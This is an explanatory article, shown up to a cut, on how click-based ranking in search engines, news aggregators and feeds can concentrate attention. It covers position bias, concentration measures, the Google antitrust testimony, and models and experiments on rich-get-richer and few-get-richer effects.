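# Rich-get-richer dynamics in news and search rankings that learn from clicks

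## How search engines and news sites use clicks to rank

Search engines, news aggregators and social media feeds hold far more items than anyone will look at, so they have to put some first. One common method is to move an item up when many people have clicked it, on the reasoning that they found it useful or interesting. This is called popularity-based ranking, a term that covers any ordering in which items with more clicks sit higher, whether clicks are the only input or one of several.

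People click on items partly because they sit near the top, so today's ranking influences the clicks that determine tomorrow's. If that effect is strong, an outlet that gets ahead early, perhaps by luck, can pull away from rivals that are just as good, because its lead attracts more clicks and those clicks extend the lead. Social scientists call this a rich-get-richer dynamic, or cumulative advantage.

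Researchers disagree about how much click-based ranking matters for news. Some expect it to concentrate most of the audience on a few large outlets. Others think it can favour small groups of outlets with committed readers. A third group worries more that personalised rankings divide audiences. A fourth thinks that search mostly widens what people read, and that habit and choice explain the rest.

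### The feedback loop

The process that all of them are arguing about has four steps:

1. A site shows a list of items.
2. Readers click the higher items more often.
3. The site counts the clicks.
4. The site reorders the list by the new counts, and the next reader sees the result.

Step 2 depends on position bias, which some papers call attention bias. This is readers' tendency to click the same item more often when it is placed higher. Readers usually start at the top, many stop once they find something good enough, and some take a high position as a sign of quality. The size of this bias varies, and experimenters measure it by changing the order of results and seeing how the clicks change.

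In a hypothetical example, a news site lists two stories, A and B, that its readers find equally interesting. The upper slot gets 60 of every 100 clicks, whichever story is there. The site puts A on top by coin toss. After 100 clicks A leads by 20, and after 1,000 it leads by 200. A's lead comes entirely from its position, but by click count it is the more popular story, so the site keeps it on top.

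A's share of the clicks never rises above 60%. Its lead in total clicks keeps growing, but its share stays at whatever the top slot gets. Something else would have to push the share up. For example, the site might print click counts beside the headlines, so that a bigger lead attracts more clicks, or the list might be long enough that stories far down get almost none.

Now suppose B is the better story, and readers who gave both the same attention would click B 25% more often. With A on top, the clicks still split roughly 55 to 45 in A's favour, so B stays below. More generally, let *b* be how many times more clicks a story gets in the upper slot than it would in the lower one (here 60/40, or 1.5), and let *q* be how attractive B is relative to A. With A on top, B gets *q/b* clicks for every click on A, so B overtakes A only if *q* is greater than *b*. When *q* is between 1/*b* and *b*, whichever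 story starts on top stays there. Position bias can therefore keep a slightly better story below, but not a much better one.

The example leaves out some randomness in real clicks. While the counts are small, a few stray clicks can swap the order, but this becomes less likely as the counts grow. Many sites also count only recent clicks, so an old lead may not last, though an item that takes the lead still gains extra clicks from its higher position.

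An operator can also correct for the bias. In the example, B got its 45 clicks in a slot that attracts two-thirds as many clicks as the upper one, so the site could count them as 68, compare that with A's 55, and move B up. To do this, the site needs to estimate how much each slot's position affects clicks, which it can do by swapping a few results at random and comparing the clicks. Whether a ranking that uses clicks has a rich-get-richer problem therefore depends a good deal on what the operator does to the clicks before counting them.

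### Measuring attention concentration

When the loop favours a few outlets, they receive most of the visits, a pattern called attention concentration. Researchers measure it mainly with top shares and the Gini coefficient. A top share is the fraction of all visits that goes to the largest one, two or ten outlets. The Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes, summarises the whole distribution in one number, from 0 when every outlet gets the same traffic to nearly 1 when one outlet among many gets all of it.

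Take five outlets that share 300 visits:

| Case | Visits to each outlet | Top outlet's share | Top two outlets' share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| One leader | 150, 60, 45, 30, 15 | 50% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Two leaders | 120, 120, 20, 20, 20 | 40% | 80% | 0.40 |

The Gini for the "one leader" case is the sum of the gaps between every pair of outlets (600 visits across ten pairs) divided by the number of outlets times the total number of visits (5 × 300, or 1,500), which gives 0.40. The Gini for the "two leaders" case is also 0.40, even though a reader would describe the two markets quite differently.

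The Gini also depends on which outlets the researcher includes. Adding five outlets with no visits to the "one leader" case raises the Gini from 0.40 to 0.70, even though readers behave the same and the top outlet still has half the traffic. So a Gini for fifty big newspapers is not comparable to one for every site that ever published a news story.

### Exposure and clicks

Both measures can describe either exposure, which is what a ranking shows a person, or clicks, which record what the person then chose. A search engine may show someone ten outlets, and she may click only the one she reads every day. Her reading is then narrow despite her broad exposure, and it would be odd to blame the ranking for that. If the engine had shown her ten versions of the same outlet's coverage, her reading would look just as narrow in a log of clicks, but the cause would be very different.

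A count of what people open in news apps can miss nearly all the news that appears on their screens. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economics of online news, cites another team's phone recordings from the 2024 US election. News apps accounted for less than 1% of participants' exposure to news content, and social media for more than 30 times as much.

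### Most-read lists, aggregators and feeds

The "most read" box on a newspaper's website is the purest example of the loop. In the simplest version, the publisher counts the clicks on each article over a recent period, perhaps an hour or a day, and ranks the articles by that count alone. Readers can also see from the label that these stories are popular, which gives them another reason to click.

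Two things limit the damage such a box can do. News dates quickly, so the top article drops out within days, however large its lead. The box also usually ranks only one publisher's articles, so it can concentrate attention on a few stories but doesn't shift attention between outlets.

The rest of a news site's front page is harder to classify. According to Capozza and colleagues, publishers began using real-time dashboards of reader behaviour in the mid-2000s and can now run systematic experiments with headlines, story placement and recommendations. An editor who sees a story doing well and moves it up manually completes the feedback loop between clicks and placement. But the editor can also leave the story where it is because something else matters more, which a ranking based only on click counts cannot do.

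Aggregators, which collect stories from many publishers, do rank outlets against each other. The best documented early case is Google News. A 2007 paper by Das, Datar, Garg and Rajaram, which Capozza and colleagues cite, described how it personalised recommendations using readers' click histories. It used collaborative filtering, a family of methods dating from 1994 that infer what a reader will value from the choices of similar readers. The resulting personalised ranking differs between users because it gives more weight to their own past behaviour or to that of people like them. Clicks still feed back into the ranking, but each click now raises a story mainly for people similar to the reader who clicked. An outlet can therefore build up a lead with one group of readers while another group never sees it.

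Social media feeds rank posts using likes, shares and comments as well as clicks and viewing time. Liking, sharing or commenting takes more effort than clicking. Platforms started ranking posts at different times. Facebook ranked its feed before Twitter did, and in 2018 it gave more weight to interactions between friends. Instagram dropped chronological order in 2016, and TikTok built its whole product around its ranking algorithm.

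Capozza and colleagues write that aggregators and social sites rank articles using their own engagement statistics, and that publishers cannot see the data behind those rankings. Publishers can see which of their articles bring in readers from other sites, which gives them a reason to produce more of the same. Past clicks can therefore affect what outlets write as well as the order in which people see it, which adds an earlier step to the four-step loop.

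### What the Google case revealed

Web search engines use clicks as one of many signals. Google has used the links between pages since its beginnings, and modern search engines also consider how well a page's text matches the query, how fresh the page is and how trustworthy its source appears. For a long time, outsiders could only guess how Google used clicks, until its engineers testified in an antitrust case.

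The US Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts beside search results, mainly by paying browser makers, phone makers and carriers to make it the default search engine. One dispute was whether those deals deprived rivals of user data, so Mehta had to decide how useful the data was. He found that it improves quality at every stage of the search process.

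The fullest account of how clicks are used in ranking is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025, in which Mehta set out the remedies against Google. Google records which link a person clicks, how long the pointer hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the person comes back from a page. A quick return presumably suggests that the page wasn't what the person wanted, which a count of clicks alone wouldn't show.

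Google feeds much of this data into a system called Navboost. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that Navboost is a memorisation system, in effect a giant table, that collects data on queries and the clicks web results received. Clicks are counted separately for each query, so an outlet that people favour when they search for football scores does not gain a lead on searches about interest rates, at least not through this table.

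A larger system, Glue, does the same for everything else on the results page, such as images, maps and boxes of related questions. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, described Glue as another name for Navboost with those other features included. Glue records the query, the user's location and type of device, the results Google displayed, and what the user did with them. An engineer would want this record of both exposure and clicks to correct for position bias, but it does not show whether Google makes the correction, or how well.

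Google trains Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

Clicks also affect rankings less directly, through the data used to train ranking models. RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, learn to match the meaning of a query to the meaning of a page, even when the two use different words. Google trained them on a sample from 70 days of search logs (the sample's size is blacked out in the public version) and on scores that human raters gave to search results. They needed a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models and gave better results. Nayak testified that RankEmbedBERT helped especially with "long-tail" queries, which few people type.

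A table of past clicks cannot help rank a page that nobody has clicked yet. A model such as RankEmbed, which has learned what good matches look like, can rank such a page highly based on its text, and human raters give it some evidence that did not come from clicks. New pages should therefore have a better chance where RankEmbed has more influence on the ranking. But RankEmbed also learned partly from clicks, so it could have learned any position bias that Google left in the logs.

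Some parts of Google's results depend little or not at all on clicks. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified that click-and-query data plays no particularly meaningful role in building the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things that Google uses to return facts. Google also does not use click data in the initial training of its Gemini language models. It considered doing so but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. The role of clicks is less clear in AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of many results pages. Google uses some "Search data" to adapt Gemini for them, but the plaintiffs never established what that data was or how much it mattered.

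The weight of clicks in Google's current ranking is not public, and the same is true of other large search engines, aggregators and feeds. The testimony shows that clicks are an important input to Google Search, but not how far an extra thousand clicks would lift a news story above an equally relevant one. Without that information, researchers can't calculate the strength of the feedback loop from the system's design, so they have to estimate it from the outside, through experiments and traffic data.

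The "feedback loop" in the case is a rich-get-richer dynamic between search engines. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which is a party's document but quotes the 2024 ruling at length, describes the loop that Mehta had in mind. Google's default deals brought it queries, the queries improved its results and its advertising income, and phone and browser makers then chose Google again because it was better and paid more. Google held 89% of the general search market. The case was not about whether Google's ranking creates a similar loop between news outlets, and the finding about search engines does not show that it does.

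### Where the case stands

Mehta's September 2025 remedies require Google to share the user data, including clicks, behind Glue and RankEmbed with approved rivals at least twice, up to a limit he left for later. Google does not have to hand over the models or the ranking signals it builds from the data. Rivals said the data would help them a great deal, and DuckDuckGo's witness thought it could save the company years of work, especially on rare queries. Google objected that a competitor could train a language model on the data to imitate Google's rankings. If Google is right, the logs contain most of what a competitor would need to reproduce the order of results, even without the formula.

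Mehta settled the wording of the final judgment in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (5 December 2025). To qualify, a rival must meet data security standards, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the search or search-advertising market. Mehta also accepted Google's request that rivals prove this again every year, since a company might otherwise collect the data and drop its plans. Makers of AI chatbots can qualify, and he said OpenAI should have no difficulty doing so.

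Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). Mehta refused the pause in May. He reasoned that the data sharing was still months away, so nobody could yet show concrete harm, but he left Google free to ask again, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The government has also appealed because it wants Mehta to reconsider his refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement.

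The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the US Department of Justice filed its brief on 21 October 2026. Both sides had asked for a date as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Google also faces pressure in Europe, where the European Union ordered it in July 2026 to share search data with rivals, according to ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). At the end of September, Google asked a court in Luxembourg to suspend the order, citing risks to privacy, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reported. In the American case, even if the government won everything it sought on data sharing, only approved competitors would receive the click logs, and Google would keep the ranking formula, including the weight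 of clicks within it.

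## The case that click-based rankings concentrate attention

The idea that search engines keep popular sites popular grew out of an argument about democracy. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many American politicians, journalists and judges expected the web to give ordinary people a public voice. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1997 that anyone with a phone line could become a "town crier". Matthew Hindman (2007), in *Voice, Equality, and the Internet*, a draft of a book on American politics online, collected many of these hopes and disputed them. He argued that anyone could publish, but that online speech followed "winners-take-all patterns" and the web's openness had helped create new political elites.

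Hindman, a political scientist, mapped the links between political websites and found that the vast majority of sites linked to the same few others, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Does the Web Democratize Politics?*, a report on a talk he gave about the work. The links followed a power law, meaning that a few sites received a very large number of links and most received almost none. For the finished book, he tracked nearly three million pages and looked at how Google and Yahoo funnelled traffic to popular outlets, according to the Goldsmith Awards' summary of *The Myth of Digital Democracy*.

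Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treats a link to a page as a vote for it. A page with many links therefore ranks high, more people find it, some of them link to it from their own sites, and it ranks higher still. Hindman argued that the dominance of popular sites would perpetuate itself in this way, and he called the result "Googlearchy", or rule by Google. A click-based ranking has the same feedback loop, with clicks in place of links.

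A map of links at one moment can't show whether he was right. A few sites would have most of the links if early leads compounded, or if those sites were much better than the rest. Telling these explanations apart required tracking the same pages over time.

### Do popular pages gain faster?

In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) downloaded 154 websites twice over seven months, taking up to 200,000 pages from each. They chose the sites from the Open Directory, a catalogue of the web. Each snapshot held between 4.6 and 5 million pages. Because those pages also linked to pages outside the sample, the two maps of links covered 13 million and 15 million pages, with about 7.8 million appearing in both.

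Cho and Roy sorted the 7.8 million pages into ten equal groups by the number of links each page had at the start, then counted the links each group gained. The top two groups gained 8 million links, more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom six gained almost none.

They repeated the comparison with PageRank, which gives more weight to links from pages that themselves have many links. A page's PageRank is the chance that someone clicking links at random is on that page at a given moment. These chances add up to a fixed total, so one group of pages can gain only if another loses. The top three groups gained, and pages between the 20th and 50th percentiles lost.

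The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A page with a hundred times as many links as another will usually gain more new ones even if both grow at the same rate, which leaves its relative lead unchanged. If their lead were compounding, the top pages would grow at a faster rate, but the results on this are mixed. Pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles grew proportionally faster than the top fifth, which Cho and Roy attribute mainly to those pages' low starting point. The PageRank comparison is better evidence because it tracks shares, but no group's total changed by more than about 2% in seven months.

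The data also can't show how much of the pattern came from search engines, because people who find pages by browsing link to popular ones too. Cho and Roy recognized this problem, but they couldn't stop people from using search engines to see what would happen, so they compared two imaginary webs.

### A web where everyone searches

In one of these webs, people follow links and never use a search engine. A page gets visits in proportion to its popularity, which Cho and Roy define as the fraction of all web users who like it. In the other web, people find pages only through a single search engine, which ranks them strictly by popularity.

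The estimate of visits in the search-only web combines two measurements. Logs from AltaVista, an early search engine, suggested that clicks are proportional to a result's position to the power −3/2, so the second result gets about 35% as many clicks as the first, and the tenth about 3%. In a snapshot of roughly 100 million pages, a page's position in a list sorted by PageRank was proportional to its PageRank to the power −3/2. Multiplying the two powers gives visits that rise with popularity to the power 9/4. A page that 90% of users like therefore gets 140 times as many visits as a page that 10% like, compared with 9 times as many when people follow links.

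Cho and Roy then added a new page to each web. Everyone who visits the page likes it, but only one user in 100 million likes it at the start. Both webs have the same total number of visits. In the link-following web, nearly everyone likes the page within 25 units of time. In the search-only web, this takes 1,650 units, or 66 times as long. For almost all of that time the page has practically no audience, and then it becomes popular nearly at once.

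The paper checks its link-following model against the growth of Google's own audience from 1998 to early 2003, which followed the predicted S-shaped curve. This supports the model of popularity without search engines, but the paper has no similar test of the model with them.

The 66-fold delay is a worst case in which people find pages only by searching, and even then the good new page eventually breaks through. If a tenth of visits come from people who follow links and the rest from search, the same equations give a delay of about 44 time units. With an even split, the delay is about 12, which is shorter than with no search engine. People who follow links become the page's first fans, and once it has climbed the rankings, the search engine sends it far more visitors than links would.

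### When a lead grows by itself

A site's early lead may never fade, which would be more troubling. Germano and Sobbrio (2018) worked out when this happens in a ranking that learns from clicks, in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*. In their model, readers arrive one at a time and look up the same question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each reader sees the same set of sites, clicks one and leaves. Every site has a ranking score, and the scores add up to 1.

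The first of the model's two rules gives the chance that a reader clicks a particular site:

**click chance = (scoreᵅ × appeal) ÷ (the sum of scoreᵅ × appeal over all sites)**

A site's appeal is how likely the reader would be to choose it if the ranking had no influence. The exponent α (alpha) sets the strength of position bias. When α is 0, readers ignore the ranking. When α is 1, a site with twice the score of an equally appealing rival gets twice as many clicks, and when α is 2, the site gets four times as many.

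The other rule updates the scores after each reader:

**new score = (1 − ν) × old score + ν × latest click chance**

Here ν (nu) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the latest click has. When ν is small, the ranking changes slowly.

Now take two sites with the same content, with scores *x* and *y*, where *x* is larger. Their appeal is equal and the sum in the click rule is the same for both, so their click chances are in the ratio (*x*/*y*)ᵅ. Each new score blends the old score with the latest click chance, using the same weights for both sites. The ratio of the new scores therefore lies between the old ratio, *x*/*y*, and the click ratio, (*x*/*y*)ᵅ. Since *x*/*y* is greater than 1, there are three cases:

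- If α is above 1, the click ratio is larger than the old ratio, so the leader's relative advantage grows.
- If α is exactly 1, the two ratios are equal and the advantage stays fixed.
- If α is below 1, the click ratio is smaller and the advantage shrinks.

That is the whole proof, and ν doesn't affect the result. It changes only how fast the scores move.

The quickest version to calculate is the one where ν is 1, so that the latest click shares simply become the new scores. This is what happens to the leader's share from a 60/40 start:

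| Round | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 60% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 60% | 51.3% |

When α is 2, the leader has nearly everything after three rounds, while at 0.5 the two sites drift back towards an even split. When α is just above 1, the leader still takes over, but slowly. At 1.1, it needs 18 rounds to pass 90%.

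Germano and Sobbrio give a larger example with 20 sites and 1,000 readers. The starting scores rise in equal steps from 0.04 to 0.06, and each reader moves the scores by about 1%. Fifteen of the sites carry the answer readers want, so they get all the clicks. If α is below 1, the fifteen tend towards equal traffic. If α is exactly 1, they keep their starting proportions. If α is above 1, traffic concentrates on the sites that started highest, and more so as α rises. By the model's equations, if two of the fifteen start at 0.06 and 0.04, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, the ratio of their scores after 1,000 readers would be about 2 to 1 with an α of 1.05 and about 3 to 1 with an α of 1.1.

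This conflicts slightly with the paper's proposition that starting scores make no difference in the long run whenever α is 1 or less. When α is exactly 1, the proposition can be true only of the total traffic to all sites with the same content, because the proof above shows that individual sites keep their initial ratio permanently.

### How little the argument needs

The proof does not depend on politics, because readers' tastes enter through the appeal term, which is the same for two sites with the same content and so cancels out. In the 20-site example, Germano and Sobbrio set the preference for like-minded news to zero, and the leading sites still widen their lead. The few-get-richer effect, their other main result about traffic, does require some readers to prefer like-minded news.

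The argument also holds when the operator favours no site and all sites are equal in quality. If α is above 1, a neutral ranking that counts clicks accurately will still produce a runaway leader, whose only advantage may be its early start. People who hold this view are concerned mainly because this can happen without anyone doing anything wrong.

Real outlets differ in quality, and the click rule determines how much more appealing a challenger must be to gain on the leader. Suppose the leader's score is *R* times the challenger's, and the challenger is *q* times as appealing. The leader then gets *R*ᵅ/*q* clicks for each click on the challenger. The ratio of their scores falls only if that number is less than *R*, so *q* must be greater than *R*ᵅ⁻¹. With α at 2 and a 60/40 start, the challenger must be more than 1.5 times as appealing. If it arrives when the leader is ahead by ten to one,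 it must be more than ten times as appealing. With α at 1.1 and the same lead, 1.26 times would be enough.

Attention can also become concentrated when α is below 1. Early leads then fade, and each site's score settles at its share of clicks. If all readers have the same tastes, that share is proportional to the site's appeal raised to the power 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.9, the power is 10, so a site that is 10% more appealing than its rival eventually gets 2.6 times the clicks, whichever site led early.

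Germano and Sobbrio (2020) point out that ranking by clicks can pool the knowledge of many people, because each click reflects some of what the reader already knew. If readers' own information is good enough, later readers are more likely to land on a correct site than they would be with a random order. The abstract of the paper, published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, presents this finding before the few-get-richer effect.

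The value of α is an assumption in the model. Cho and Roy's value of 9/4 plays a similar role and is well above 1, but it comes from one search engine's logs and from a ranking based on links.

### What the model leaves out

Each reader in the model searches once, and everybody searches for the same thing. This leaves out habitual readers, who go straight to the same newspaper every morning wherever a search engine ranks it. Real readers also type many different queries. Santo Fortunato and colleagues say this spreads traffic overall, though Germano and Sobbrio reply that the rich-get-richer dynamic still operates within each topic.

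The model also assumes that content never changes, so it doesn't account for how quickly news goes out of date. An outlet's lead could outlast any one story, since its next story may start from a higher score. The model also doesn't capture how outlets respond to their rank. A low-ranked outlet might write better headlines, while the leader might spend its extra advertising income on more reporters, which would strengthen its lead. Germano and Sobbrio leave out new entrants too, although they suspect that a newcomer would struggle to take traffic from established sites because it would start with a low rank.

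Readers in the model click high results more often, but they don't take a high rank as evidence that a result is right. If some did, their clicks would depend even more on rank, which would have much the same effect as a higher α. Readers who distrusted the ranking would have the opposite effect.

In a 2019 revision that keeps the threshold at 1, Germano and Sobbrio consider much better-informed readers, who know how the ranking works and can see its entire history. They concede that seeing the entire history is a strong assumption. If these readers care only about getting the right answer, they can work out from the first few clicks what the earliest visitors believed. Soon everyone follows those visitors and ignores their own information, so all the clicks go to sites with one answer, whether or not it is correct. But if readers also have a slight taste for news that confirms their views,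 their clicks keep revealing what they privately know, and eventually nearly everyone finds the right answer. Neither case shows how traffic divides between sites that give the same answer.

The model also averages out luck. Its scores respond to the probability of a click rather than to actual clicks, so two identical sites with equal scores stay equal forever. With real clicks, one would get ahead by chance. Suppose two equally good sites start with one click each, every new click adds one to a site's count, and readers choose in proportion to the counts (an α of 1). This process is called Pólya's urn, and in the long run every split between the two sites is equally likely. The leading site could end up with 55% of the clicks or 95%, depending on early luck.

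Perhaps the most important simplification is that readers respond to a score, when real readers see a list. The top site on a list holds the same position whether it leads by ten clicks or ten million. Germano and Sobbrio also try a version that lists 20 sites in order of total clicks, where each step up the list multiplies a site's chance of a click by 1.5. If all the sites are equally appealing, the top one gets a third of the clicks and the top five get 87%. Those shares then stay constant, as they did on the two-story news site described earlier.

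A plain list therefore concentrates clicks heavily, but only up to a limit. One site can take nearly all the clicks only if the size of its lead also matters, as it would if the page showed click counts or gave a site more space as its lead grew.

### Promoting unproven pages at random

Cho and Roy ended by recommending that search engines identify good new pages early and promote them for a short time. In their search-only web, raising a new page's initial following from one fan per 100 million users to one per million cuts the time it takes to break through from 1,650 time units to about 5. But a search engine that judges pages by their popularity can't tell which new ones are good until people have seen them.

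In 2005 Sandeep Pandey, working with Cho, Roy and others, proposed getting around this by inserting a few unproven pages at random places in a list of search results otherwise sorted by popularity. The good ones collect clicks and can then rise without help, while the bad ones drop back. The people who happen to see these pages provide the first few fans, as the link-followers do in Cho and Roy's other web.

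Random promotion works less well against an established leader that is just as good as its rivals. In the earlier example of two identical sites, if a fraction *e* of readers see the sites in random order and split their clicks evenly, while everyone else follows the click rule, the early lead disappears only when (1 − *e*) × α is less than 1. If a tenth of readers see the random order, the lead disappears for any α up to about 1.1. With α at 2, the leader still ends up with about 95% of the clicks, and the operator would have to randomise the order for more than half of readers to bring the two sites level.

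Randomising also wastes some of readers' time, because many unproven pages are bad. A search engine can make up for this over the years that a good page stays useful, but a news site has to start again with every day's stories. By the time it has learned which ones readers like, many of them are no longer news.

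## The case that like-minded readers lift small groups of outlets

The proof that an early lead can grow by itself compared two sites with the same content, so readers' tastes favored neither one. Tastes do matter when sites disagree. Suppose most sites on a results page report that a vaccine is safe and a few report that it is dangerous. Readers who already fear the vaccine will look for those few, even near the bottom of the list. Because their clicks are concentrated on a few sites, those sites rise in the ranking, and undecided readers then start clicking them too.

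A side can therefore get more total traffic because it has fewer sites. Germano and Sobbrio named this the "advantage of the fewer", and later papers call it the few-get-richer effect. It depends on like-minded preference, which is readers' tendency to choose news that agrees with what they already believe. This preference moves traffic between sides, but it can't help one site overtake an equal one on the same side, because both appeal to the same readers.

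In Germano and Sobbrio's model, the effect appears whenever α, the strength of position bias, is above 0, whereas a runaway leader requires α above 1. The effect fades away when α is very large.

### Readers pulled two ways

Each reader in the model starts with a hunch about the right answer and an impression of what most sites report. The reader gives a weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, to news that fits the hunch, and the remaining weight, 1 − γ, to the majority report.

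A reader whose hunch matches the majority report clicks only on majority sites. A reader whose hunch goes against it is torn between the two, and would click on a dissenting site with probability γ if the ranking had no influence. Torn readers produce the effect, because a higher position can lead them to click on either kind of site.

If γ is 0, every reader follows the majority report, and if γ is 1, every reader follows their hunch. In both cases, no reader weighs one against the other, so the ranking can affect which site a reader clicks but not which side they choose. The number of sites on a side therefore makes no difference to its traffic.

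### One dissenting site against nineteen

Suppose there are 20 sites, γ is 0.33 and α is 1. Everyone can tell what the majority report is. 55% of readers privately agree with it, and the other 45% are torn. If the search engine shuffled the sites for each reader, the dissenting sites would together get 0.45 × 0.33, or about 15%, of the clicks, however many of them there were.

Now let the engine rank by clicks. Call the dissenting side's long-run share of traffic *s* and its number of sites *k*. Scores stop moving once each site's score equals its share of clicks, so *s* has to satisfy this equation:

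**s = 0.45 × (γ × s/k) ÷ [γ × s/k + (1 − γ) × (1 − s)/(20 − k)]**

Here *s*/*k* is the score of each dissenting site and (1 − *s*)/(20 − *k*) is the score of each majority site. The fraction is the chance that a torn reader picks the dissenting side. Rearranging gives a formula that needs only a calculator, with *c* standing for *k*/(20 − *k*):

**s = [0.45γ − (1 − γ)c] ÷ [γ − (1 − γ)c]**

With one dissenting site, *c* is 1/19 and the formula gives 0.113/0.295, or 38%. With four to nine sites, the numerator is negative, so the side's share shrinks to zero. The table also includes results for a weaker position bias, calculated by raising both scores in the first equation to the power 0.5.

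| Dissenting sites (of 20) | Random order | Ranked by clicks, α = 0.5 | Ranked by clicks, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | 0% |
| 9 | 15% | 5% | 0% |

The starting scores explain the pattern. Every site begins with 5% of the total score, and the first readers give the dissenting side about 15% of their clicks, however many sites it has. A single dissenting site therefore gets a share of clicks three times its share of the score, so it climbs and more torn readers choose it. Three sites begin with 15% of the score between them and stay roughly where they are. Four begin with 20% but get only 15% of the clicks, so they fall.

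The lone dissenting site ranks first, with 38% of the traffic against about 3% for each of the other nineteen. It would rank first with any γ above 0.11. The majority side also gets more traffic when it has fewer sites, taking all of it with sixteen sites and 62% with nineteen. The only exception is at the halfway point, where a side that grows from nine sites to eleven becomes the majority and gains the readers who want the majority report.

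The zeros in the last column depend on the extreme assumption that everyone recognises the majority report. Nobody is then fully committed to the dissenting side, so nothing stops its traffic from falling to zero. If one reader in ten gets the majority report wrong, about 4.5% of readers have a hunch and an impression that both point to the dissenting side, and they click nowhere else. With α at 1, one dissenting site then gets 46% of the traffic, four get 24% and nine get 7%, compared with 22% under random order. Being in a smaller group is still a large advantage, but a large dissenting minority no longer loses all its traffic.

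### Do readers choose a side or a site?

These results depend on Germano and Sobbrio's assumption that readers see sites that agree with each other as perfect substitutes. They divide a side's appeal equally among its sites, so in effect a reader picks a side first and then a site. A reader torn between sides is therefore as strongly drawn to one dissenting site as to four together.

Readers may instead weigh each site separately, so that four dissenting sites have four times the appeal of one. The number of sites then has no effect when α is 1, and the side with more sites gains when α is below 1. Germano and Sobbrio found in their 2019 revision that the effect also reverses, so that fewer outlets draw less traffic, if readers respond weakly enough to both rank and content.

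The assumption that readers pick a side first seems reasonable for someone who wants a yes-or-no answer about a vaccine. It is less convincing for newspapers, because two left-leaning papers can differ considerably in their reporters, subjects and prices, and a reader who likes one may not accept the other as a substitute.

The model also keeps the number of sites on each side fixed, though a side's success would attract more sites to it. With two dissenting sites in the example, each gets about 14% of the traffic, while a majority site gets 4%. With three, each gets slightly less than a majority site does. A site that cared only about traffic would therefore gain by switching to the dissenting side until it had about three sites, when their combined traffic would be roughly what they would get if results were ranked in random order. Germano and Sobbrio doubt that this many sites would switch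 when the dissenting report is dubious, because mainstream sites have reputations to protect.

### A proof for ordinary lists

In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) proved a version of the effect for plain lists ordered by total clicks. Moving an item up one place multiplies its chance of a click by *b*, the same quantity as in the two-story example. The items belong to two classes. Some readers want one class, an equal share want the other, and the rest are indifferent.

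Their proposition compares two lists of *M* items that differ only in how many items belong to a given class. The class draws more total traffic in the list where it is small than in the one where it is large, once enough readers have clicked, if

- its smaller size is below *M*/(1 + *b*),
- its larger size is above *bM*/(1 + *b*), and
- the share of readers committed to either class is small enough.

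The size condition comes from comparing an item from the small class with one from the large class directly above it. The small-class item's lower position reduces its clicks by a factor of *b*. But an indifferent reader is equally likely to want either class, and the small class divides that demand among fewer items. The lower item therefore gets more clicks, and moves up, if the large class has more than *b* times as many items. With 20 items and *b* at 1.22, the proof covers any class of nine or fewer compared with one of eleven or more. With *b* at 2, it covers only six or fewer against fourteen or more. For sizes in between, the list may settle into more than one final order. Germano and colleagues expected the result to hold there too but did not prove it.

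The proof requires committed readers to be scarce, which is odd because the usual explanation of the effect starts with them. The paper's introduction describes indifferent readers as clicking only by rank, but in the formula they also pick a class first. With three dog pictures and seventeen cat pictures, each dog picture is 5.7 times as attractive as each cat picture to someone who has no preference between dogs and cats. Indifferent readers therefore push the small class up with hardly any need for committed readers.

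The paper's simulations fit this reading. Each has 100 users and 20 items, with the items of one class starting at the bottom. The effect grew with the share of indifferent users, at least when everyone else clicked only on their favourite class. It also persisted when seven times as many users preferred the other class.

### Cats and dogs

Germano and colleagues then tested the idea on 786 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither, then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons, each for a photo of a cat or a dog. They clicked one to see the photo and rate it. Only three or four buttons fitted on the screen at first. The cat photos always started at the top and the dog photos at the bottom.

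Each person joined one of eight groups. In four of them, the list reordered itself after every click, with the most-clicked photo on top. The other four had the same mixes of photos in a fixed order.

| Dog photos (of 20) | Dog share of clicks, live ranking | Dog people in that group | Dog share of clicks, fixed order | Dog people in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53% | 55% | 44% | 51% |
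| 12 | 69% | 50% | 37% | 51% |
| 8 | 76% | 65% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 71% | 55% | 27% | 50% |

Three dog photos drew more clicks under live ranking than seventeen did, as the theory predicts. In a fixed order, three drew far fewer.

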